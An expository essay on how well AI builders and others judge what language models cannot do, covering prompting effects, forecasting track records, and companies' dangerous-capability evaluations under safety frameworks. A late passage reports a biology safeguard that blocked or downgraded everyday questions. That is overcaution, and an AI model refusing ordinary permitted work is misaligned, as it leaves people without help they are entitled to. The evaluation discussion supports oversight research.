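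### One failed prompt

An early user of GPT-3 observed that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. *Sampling* means having a model generate text, with some randomness in the choice of each token. If a model correctly answers a question that it could not have guessed, it has that knowledge. If it answers wrongly, it may lack the knowledge, the prompt may have been confusing, or a bad token may have been picked by chance early on.

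The opposing argument starts from the idea that a model with an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure should make people less confident that it has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this but point out that the failure may have a better explanation. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark, but nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions.

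Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of treating every failure as evidence of a missing ability "auxiliary oversight" (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024). Tasks usually demand something besides the ability being tested. In a false-belief test, for example, the model must predict where someone will look for an object that another person moved in their absence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained only to predict text may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one.

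The best-known demonstration of how much prompting matters is *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), by Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google. They mostly tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When they asked it directly for answers to problems from MultiArith, a set of multi-step school word problems, it got 17.7% right. They then added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and fed that text back with a request for the final number. Accuracy rose to 78.7%. On the harder GSM8K problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

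They also tried other sentences on MultiArith:

| Text added before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |

The successful sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of these problems. Testers at the time usually put a few solved examples in the prompt. Eight examples that gave only the answers raised the score to just 33.8%, while eight that showed the working raised it to 93.0%. So a careful tester who followed normal practice could have missed most of the model's ability.

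The sentence did not improve results on common-sense questions. It also did not help small models, presumably because they had no such ability to bring out. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports a longer sentence, found by automatic search, that worked better and raised the MultiArith score to 82.0%.

OpenAI seems to have made this kind of mistake with GPT-3. Its researchers reported that the model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, the test of word meanings. Users later reported scores above 70% with better prompts. If they were right, GPT-3 could already do better than guessing when OpenAI published its result. Other researchers found that OpenAI's ten-example prompt for translating French worked worse than a simple prompt with no examples.

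The maxim's weakness is that nobody can try every prompt, so anyone who wants to believe in a hidden ability can always say that the right prompt has not turned up yet. But repeated failures are evidence that the ability is missing. If each attempt had a 50% chance of revealing an ability the model has, five independent attempts would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Five slight rewordings of one prompt are not independent, so a tester learns more from very different approaches.

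A prompt that brings out one ability can also hide another. Users had stopped GPT-3 from giving serious answers to nonsense questions by using a prompt that let it reply "Yo be real" instead. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested a version of this prompt that also let the model say "I don't know". GPT-3 then dismissed some meaningful questions as nonsense and said it did not know the answers to many easy ones.

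### Does elicitation still matter?

Current models need less prompting to reason, since developers train them to do it, but the software around a model, called a *scaffold*, can still change its results a great deal. The scaffold controls things such as whether the model plans before it acts and whether it checks its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a full plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

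On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes attempts that a software fault may have spoiled, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. Opus was the strongest of the three Anthropic models and gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

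The comparison has flaws. The simplest scaffold had slightly different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, and turning them on might have reduced or increased the differences. Still, the result fits earlier work Starace cites, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

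A builder usually has more time and computing power to test a model than an outsider does, so builders should underrate their own models less often. But thousands of users try far more things than any company does before a release. Within about a year, GPT-3's users found prompts that OpenAI had missed.

### Experience that goes out of date

Builders form their impressions from particular models, which are soon replaced. Andrej Karpathy's low opinion of coding agents in October 2025 was out of date by the end of December. If METR's time horizons grew steadily between March 2025 and November 2026, someone judging by six-month-old models would have underestimated the length of task that models could complete by a factor of about 2.7. This figure is rough because METR changed its tasks during that period.

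Published research has the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 is about eight points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier. Yet about half of the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

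The 10.45 figure is probably too high, or at least uncertain, because most papers did not give test dates and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The researchers did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Most of those papers came from people who use models rather than build them, and builders have access to the newest models. But builders are also influenced by methods that failed years ago. One of Deep Blue's programmers had seen every attempt to imitate human judgement in chess fail, and neural networks later did something very similar in Go. People tend to remember that an approach failed but forget how little data and computing power they had when they tried it.

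Knowing one model well can also make its flaws look permanent. An essay written after GPT-3's release, *larger language models may disappoint you*, forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. It predicted that they would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that "little will come of it". The mathematical proofs that models found in 2026 show that this was wrong, although those models had extra training as well as greater size.

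Out-of-date experience can also lead people to overrate a system. Someone who had watched earlier weaknesses disappear with each new model might have expected false answers to be gone by now, but models still give them.

### Modesty as a professional norm

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman says he thinks researchers often make language systems sound weaker than they are, because they want to counter hype. He calls this *underclaiming*. His main example concerns a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested programs that answered questions about a passage by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. The added sentences fooled the programs but not people, and the best program's score fell from 81 to 39.

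By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, making about half as many errors. But researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it still held. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper that used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

Such delays were common. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay was nearly three years. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with much the same software, got 96% right. Readers of the literature would therefore compare the latest models' successes with older models' failures. Bowman adds that researchers routinely replicate earlier successes with each new model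 but seldom retest earlier failures.

Researchers can also underclaim by stretching a sound argument. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman thinks this is convincing if "meaning" is the relation between words and the world outside language. On that definition, a program could translate perfectly without access to meaning, so the argument doesn't show how well a program will translate. Later papers nevertheless cited the argument as though it showed that models would do badly at tasks.

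His last example is tests that researchers build from questions a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models do badly too. In his slides for *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman points out that someone could build a test like this for people, and a careful person would also score zero on it. These tests help researchers find weaknesses, but the scores do not measure how capable a model is.

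Bowman is especially worried about researchers who play down what a system can do in the hope that nobody will use it for harm. If a company can see that the system works, it will stop trusting those researchers, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

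One reader of a draft agreed about the errors but doubted that they came from a wish to fight hype. The reader argued that academics in every field underclaim, even in fields without hype. Researchers who have invented a new method want the existing ones to look bad, and people writing long reviews copy old descriptions without checking them. The reader added that some of the papers Bowman criticised mentioned the 2017 failure and then presented a method that was supposed to fix it, which doesn't fit a wish to reduce hype. Bowman largely accepted this.

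Builders more commonly have a motive to make their own system look good. Delphi's developers, for example, advertised that their model for making moral judgements was over 90% accurate, compared with 52% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% when they put some examples in the prompt.

If the reader was right, researchers will mostly underrate other people's systems and their own earlier ones, but will tend to overrate a new system they are presenting. A builder's claim that a system cannot do something is then more credible if they are promoting that system than if they hope to replace it. Bowman's evidence fits either explanation, and it comes mainly from academics, so it is little help in estimating how often companies underclaim.

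### Interests on both sides

A company can gain by making its system sound weak. Warnings about false answers help protect it from blame when a customer relies on one. Google's statement that LaMDA imitated human conversation helped the company answer an engineer whose claims were attracting ridicule. Laws that impose duties on the makers of powerful models also give a company a reason to describe its model as less powerful.

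The same company may also have to raise money, which gives it a reason to overstate what its system can do. OpenAI's mistaken announcement about the ten Erdős problems, for example, made GPT-5 look better than it was. A claim about how a model works can also help a company in one dispute and hurt it in another. Millière and Buckner mention lawsuits, including one by the New York Times, that document GPT-4 reproducing long passages of copyrighted text word for word. A company facing such a suit would rather not say that its model stores and copies text, whereas one accused of having built a sentient machine has good reason to stress that the model is imitating people.

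People building a rival kind of system benefit if language models turn out to be a dead end. Yann LeCun and Thore Graepel are both in this position, with new companies to promote. Their opponents at companies that sell language models have at least as much money at stake.

A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. It helps to know whether the speaker said the same thing when it was inconvenient. LeCun did when he was at Meta, so his new company cannot be the source of his opinion. François Chollet readily admitted how well o3 had done on his own test, which made his remaining doubts about the model more credible.

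### What builders know that outsiders do not

Builders know what is in the training data and can search it for a test question and its answer. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's training data, so Millière and Buckner had to guess its size from other models, such as Google's PaLM 2, which was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Kojima and colleagues list the lack of public information about training data as a limitation of their study. They thought memorisation was an unlikely explanation because so many models improved on so many tasks, but they could not check. A builder's statement that a model had already seen a problem is therefore much better evidence that it recalled the answer than an outsider's suspicion.

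Developers are also telling outsiders less about their models than they used to. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2026 report that the average score on an index of such disclosure had fallen from 58 to 40.

Developers also know which training runs failed. Companies mostly publish what worked, so DeepSeek's account of its unsuccessful attempt at tree search was unusually informative. Someone who has seen ten approaches fail has a better idea of how hard a problem is than someone who has read about the one that succeeded. But a later team may succeed where those approaches failed, with more computing power or a small change in the method.

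Builders learn what their unreleased models can do before outsiders do. Before OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had settled the unit distance problem, its staff knew something about AI's mathematical ability that outside experts could not. A company can therefore truthfully say that its public model lacks an ability that an unreleased model already has, so anyone relying on such a statement needs to know which models it covers.

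Finally, builders know how they produced a demonstration. One person who generated poetry with GPT-2 had to read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth keeping, but only about five with GPT-3. A reader who sees only the chosen poem cannot tell which model required more sorting. Douglas Lenat's estimate of how much EURISKO contributed to its war game victory is valuable because he had seen all the bad ideas he threw away.

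## How do builders' denials compare with their promises and with other people's forecasts?

Many of the builders' famous promises came true decades late, and some have not come true at all. If builders simply tended to underrate machines, most of their promises would have come true early. A builder's mistake also means less if everyone else making forecasts at the time made it too.

### Promises with dates

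Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture 39 years after the talk.

Simon's best-known promise was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to a book of 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so he was not forecasting the end of human employment, though people often assume he was. But his claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong, whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

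It is less certain that some early promises were made. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald", which suggests careless reporting. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

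The famous promises were not typical even of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Writers quote the boldest optimists of that period, as they do the boldest sceptics of later ones.

### Hinton's errors in opposite directions

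Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither of the two other leading researchers on stage objected.

Both deadlines have passed, and radiologists are doing well. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. These figures show that Hinton gave bad advice, but they are weaker evidence about his forecast, since a hospital might hire more radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. Gans also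 separates the prediction from the advice.

Hinton later conceded that his prediction was wrong about the speed, though he still thought it was right about the direction. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he said he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program that reads images well does only part of their job.

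In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told the New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. So he had been too optimistic about one profession and, by his own later judgement, too pessimistic about AI in general. Nobody can score the second error yet, because his original estimate could still turn out to be right. But adjusting all of Hinton's forecasts in the same direction would have made one of these two worse.

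### Self-driving cars

Many promises about self-driving cars failed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and none of those had come true by the start of 2026. Elon Musk promised a drive across the United States without human control for 2017 and a million robot taxis for 2020, according to *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (Keenable, 2026). Many of these executives knew the technology only second-hand and had cars or shares to sell.

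The Keenable list contains 44 missed forecasts about AI, and only two of them were too pessimistic. This does not show that optimism is the more common error, because the list includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, and a claim that machines will never do something has no deadline. One of the two pessimistic forecasts is also misdescribed. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories saying that the era of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was over, but the list records this as a prediction that the era itself would be over.

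A promise can also be late without being far wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable counts this as a miss, citing later estimates that AI wrote 25–30% of code at large companies. But by December 2025, AI agents were writing most of Andrej Karpathy's code.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, at MIT and at several companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Each of these is in effect a denial that applies only until a stated year, which is rare, and he does not change the wording afterwards.

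| Prediction of January 2018 | Date given | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A talking agent that keeps long-term context | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, on sale in 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
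| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was aiming for ten cities by the end of 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area of one major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something very similar in San Francisco |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

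Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and that he was slightly too optimistic overall. But the format helps him, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the thing arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. A forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing dates far enough in the future. Brooks did not do that, and several of his dates now look early.

Brooks's prediction about taxis in San Francisco is the best candidate for a denial that failed. He did not expect the service he described until 2032, but by the start of 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had one there that looked like it. Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing" because people at a control centre advise the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation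 that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

That is a real difference from what companies had promised. But the remote staff give a car instructions and do not steer it, so most people in 2018 would probably have called it driverless. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff towards his forecast about 50 cities, which was safe whether or not he counted them. If he also counted them towards his forecast about one city, that forecast would be wrong by about seven years.

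Brooks's success in predicting the "next big thing" is also doubtful. Language models are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same post, so they grew out of deep learning and did not replace it. He readily admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

Brooks was mostly forecasting how quickly machines would spread through the physical world, which he argues people confuse with the speed of research. A delivery robot has to cope with every unfamiliar staircase, whereas a model has to find a proof only once, so his caution about robots is a poor guide to what language models will do in mathematics. His judgement about language models is less sound. He writes that they have learned "not facts about the world" but a probability distribution over the next word, yet Anthropic's experiment with Dallas and Texas suggests that they have learned facts as well.

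Brooks now predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, so he knows the difficulties. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he would also benefit if customers agreed with him.

### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 were about when machines would match human intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single date, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of the 95 forecasts, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 33.

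Among the experts' forecasts, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of non-experts' forecasts. Fifteen of the 95 forecasts had already failed, and these followed much the same pattern. Between 1959 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good also repeatedly put major advances in AI 16 to 24 years away. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, and in 1970 he put it at around 1994.

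A date about 20 years away is close enough to make the work sound important, but far enough off that the forecaster may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little sign of this, as only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

These results suggest that experts and non-experts choose dates in a similar way. They can't show that the two groups are equally accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future. The experts also don't represent builders in general. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The 95 forecasts also leave out anyone who said human-level AI would never arrive, so they can't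 show whether denials do worse than promises.

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly at forecasting human-level AI. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. These forecasters get no such feedback. A developer who says that today's model cannot multiply can test the claim immediately, which may be why developers' papers were so accurate about present weaknesses.

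### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

Outsiders have sometimes forecast better than builders. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, who included Minsky and the designer of an early mass-produced computer, thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. The plan was detailed and the organisers had excellent credentials, but the problems took decades.

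The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lacked the builders' credentials when he attacked the field in 1965. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, decent chess programs were a long way off and ambiguous language would give computers great trouble. But he also concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and suggested that they would need something other than digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable person in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the builders over Dreyfus. However, they chose famous cases, which can't be used to estimate how often outsiders do better.

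In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on speech and text recognition, published predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, which the researchers considered impressive because many of the predictions were so specific. Kurzweil had reviewed his predictions himself and counted 102 of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another.

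The second of those scores is 86%. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, puts the true figure for the same predictions at 7%. No scoring method is obviously right, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to rely on a forecaster's own score. That includes Brooks's scores, although he makes them easier to check by reprinting the original wording and explaining his verdicts.

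### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared their median forecasts with what had happened by mid-2023. By his count, AI reached six milestones early and was late for six. The dates in his table seem to show eight late milestones, but three of these were late by a year or less. On either count, the researchers had no strong bias towards optimism or pessimism.

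Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached sooner than forecast. None could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024. The early ones reflect badly on the forecasts, because eight of the nine fell outside the range of dates that the researchers were 90% sure of.

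Some of the nine had happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. They might have assumed that the question was about something harder because this had already been done. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, according to the judges Alexander used, reached five new milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

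Alexander suspects that many of the researchers surveyed were not really forecasting. If "hard but not impossible" feels like six years away, people will give that answer in both 2016 and 2022, and it will look wise only the first time. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. In 2016 the researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138.

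Their forecasts about mathematics have since proved much too late. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, was 2051, and in 2022 it was 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, well above the best human score. For proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, the median forecast moved from 2066 to 2037 between the same two years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a result of that standard by settling the unit distance problem, but people chose the problem, and the forecast question also required the machine to choose its own theorems.

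Armstrong and Sotala had warned that nobody can predict when a new idea will arrive, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Coulom's guess about Go was wrong for this reason, since DeepMind had an idea he lacked.

Grace surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2047, 13 years earlier than the date researchers had given a year before. So AI researchers as a group have recently been revising forecasts they now consider too pessimistic, at least about the date of human-level AI.

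### Professional forecasters and benchmarks

General forecasting skill does not seem to make up for a lack of knowledge about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) held a tournament of 172 questions for 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%.

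The tournament also covered three tests of language models: competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding long texts. Both groups underestimated progress. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. The four results are not independent, because someone who underestimates how fast language models improve will probably get all four questions wrong.

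Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have also found AI harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on AI. He adds that the AI questions may have been harder.

Forecasts for a year ahead have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the best scores of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were less accurate on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. The respondents could start from current scores and extend a trend. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath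 score from 2% to 24%, so the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 computer scientists, 1972 | When will machines reach adult human intelligence? | 27% said within 20 years | They did not |
| 62 experts and 33 others, 1950–2012 | When will AI match people? | 34% and 39% said in 16 to 25 years | All 15 forecasts that had come due were wrong |
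| 352 researchers, 2016 | When will AI reach 32 milestones? | Median dates from 2019 to 2066 | Six early and six late by 2023, on Alexander's count |
| About 740 researchers, 2022 | The same milestones | Median dates from 2024 to 2037 | Nine early by 2023 |
| AI specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | Results on four tests | Average chance of 24.6% and 9.7% for what happened | AI did better than most of them expected |
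| Survey respondents, for the end of 2025 | Best scores on FrontierMath, OSWorld and Cybench | 40%, 60% and 62% | 40.7%, 72.6% and 82% |

The institute now surveys a panel of 339 experts, including people from the AI industry, about once a month. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's summary of one recent round, which asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report, not just the summary, is sensible.

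### Guessing what GPT-4 could do

People can also misjudge a model that already exists. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, published an online quiz about GPT-4. For each task, players gave the probability that the model could do it, then saw what the model had done.

Carlini used a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. A player who gives probability *p* to the correct answer receives a penalty of −ln *p*. Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per question. With 99% confidence, the penalty is only 0.01 for a right answer but 4.6 for a wrong one. A player who is 99% sure about each of seven tasks and wrong about one of them has an average penalty of 0.67, hardly better than answering 50% throughout. The same arithmetic applies to a builder who says flatly that a model "cannot" do something.

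The quiz fairly tests whether people know what a model will do with a given prompt, which may not be the best the model can do. Anyone could play, so the results do not show whether people who build language models would have done better than people who only use them.

### Denials from outside

Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited critics of AI, is a writer who runs a public relations firm and does not build AI. Luu reviewed his predictions in 2026 and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Many were about business. For example, Zitron said Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

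Zitron's denials about ability were no more accurate. In 2024 he argued that the rate at which models made up facts would barely fall further, and that this capped their performance at its current level. In January 2026 he wrote that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", although scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen steeply during the previous year.

OpenAI had warned of the same weakness in its report on GPT-4 without claiming that it would limit progress. Zitron made that claim, and scores soon rose above the limit he had predicted.

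ChatGPT supplied a list of predictions, and Luu read the linked articles and removed any predictions that could not be tested or were almost certain to come true, so the sample is not random. One of the removed predictions was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Removing it was reasonable, but it left Zitron with one fewer correct prediction. Luu also expects the review to contain mistakes, because reading so much bad reasoning makes a reviewer careless.

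Another outsider, Marcus, reports the opposite result in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he says that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. He scored them himself, and one-year predictions favor anyone who expects little to change. For 2026, he predicts that AI with general human abilities will not arrive that year or the next, and that household humanoid robots will be nearly all demonstration and very little product, as Brooks also thinks. Critics who say what AI won't do soon can have a very different record from critics who say what it will never do, even if both dislike the technology.

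### Where are the people who train the leading models?

None of the group results above are reported separately for people who train the most advanced models. The researchers in Grace's surveys had published at relevant conferences, but Alexander notes that many worked on things like computer vision or robot arms. The experts in the 2022 tournament included specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and climate as well as AI. The institute's new panel includes people from the industry, and its results could eventually show whether they forecast better than academics.

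In the surveys, the 2016 forecasts of AI researchers in general erred about equally in both directions, while their 2022 forecasts were much too cautious about language and mathematics. A builder who doubted language models in 2022 was therefore making a common mistake, and it would be unfair to attribute it to being a builder. The cases also don't show that builders' denials are worse than outsiders', because Zitron, Marcus and the builders in earlier cases were not answering the same questions at the same time.

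A proper comparison would ask people who train leading models, other AI researchers and outsiders for probabilities on the same dated questions in advance. It would also have to separate the effect of builders' inside knowledge from the effect of having thought about the question. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quotes, came to expect advanced AI sooner after he took a job at OpenAI. He said this was mostly because he had sat down and tried to think the question through, rather than because of anything he learned there.

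## How reliable are companies' findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Developers of the leading AI models regularly state in writing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Before releasing a model, several companies test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or take over the work of the company's own researchers. These companies have set themselves rules for such risks, called *safety frameworks*. The rules define *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. If a company finds that a model is below a threshold, it may release the model with fewer safeguards.

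In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 under different levels of protection. According to the *System Card* (2025) released with them, Anthropic had ruled out that Sonnet 4 needed its "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly concern biological risks. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Under this rule, a company must add safeguards whenever it is unsure, so it needs good evidence to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But Anthropic's chief executive and another officer make the final decision, so the company also judges whether its own evidence is good enough.

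A company has a commercial reason to find that its model is below the threshold for a dangerous ability, because safeguards make the product less useful to customers. When people asked Claude Fable 5 about biology, the system often switched to a weaker model, even for everyday questions such as how to interpret lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85%. However, a company would also suffer badly if its finding were wrong and someone used the model in an attack.

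### How the argument works, and where it can fail

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Choose tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do.
2. Get the best performance out of the model.
3. Show that it still fails.
4. Allow a margin for improvements that people may make after the release.

The choice of tasks determines what a failure proves. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic tests for this with a set of short research tasks, on the grounds that a model that failed most of them could not do the job. But a model that passes may still be unable to do the job, which involves projects lasting weeks, so the test is useful only until models get good at it. Anthropic said a score below 0.6 would rule the ability out. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, and six months later Claude Opus 4.5 scored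 0.604. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold, but now relied partly on a staff survey and on impressions of how the model handled long tasks.

Even the developer finds it difficult to get a model's best performance. On the same tasks, Opus 4 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic thought this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. This didn't change the verdict on Opus 4, which scored far below the 0.6 threshold. But if a badly tuned prompt had lowered Opus 4.5's score by even 0.005, that model would have fallen below the threshold.

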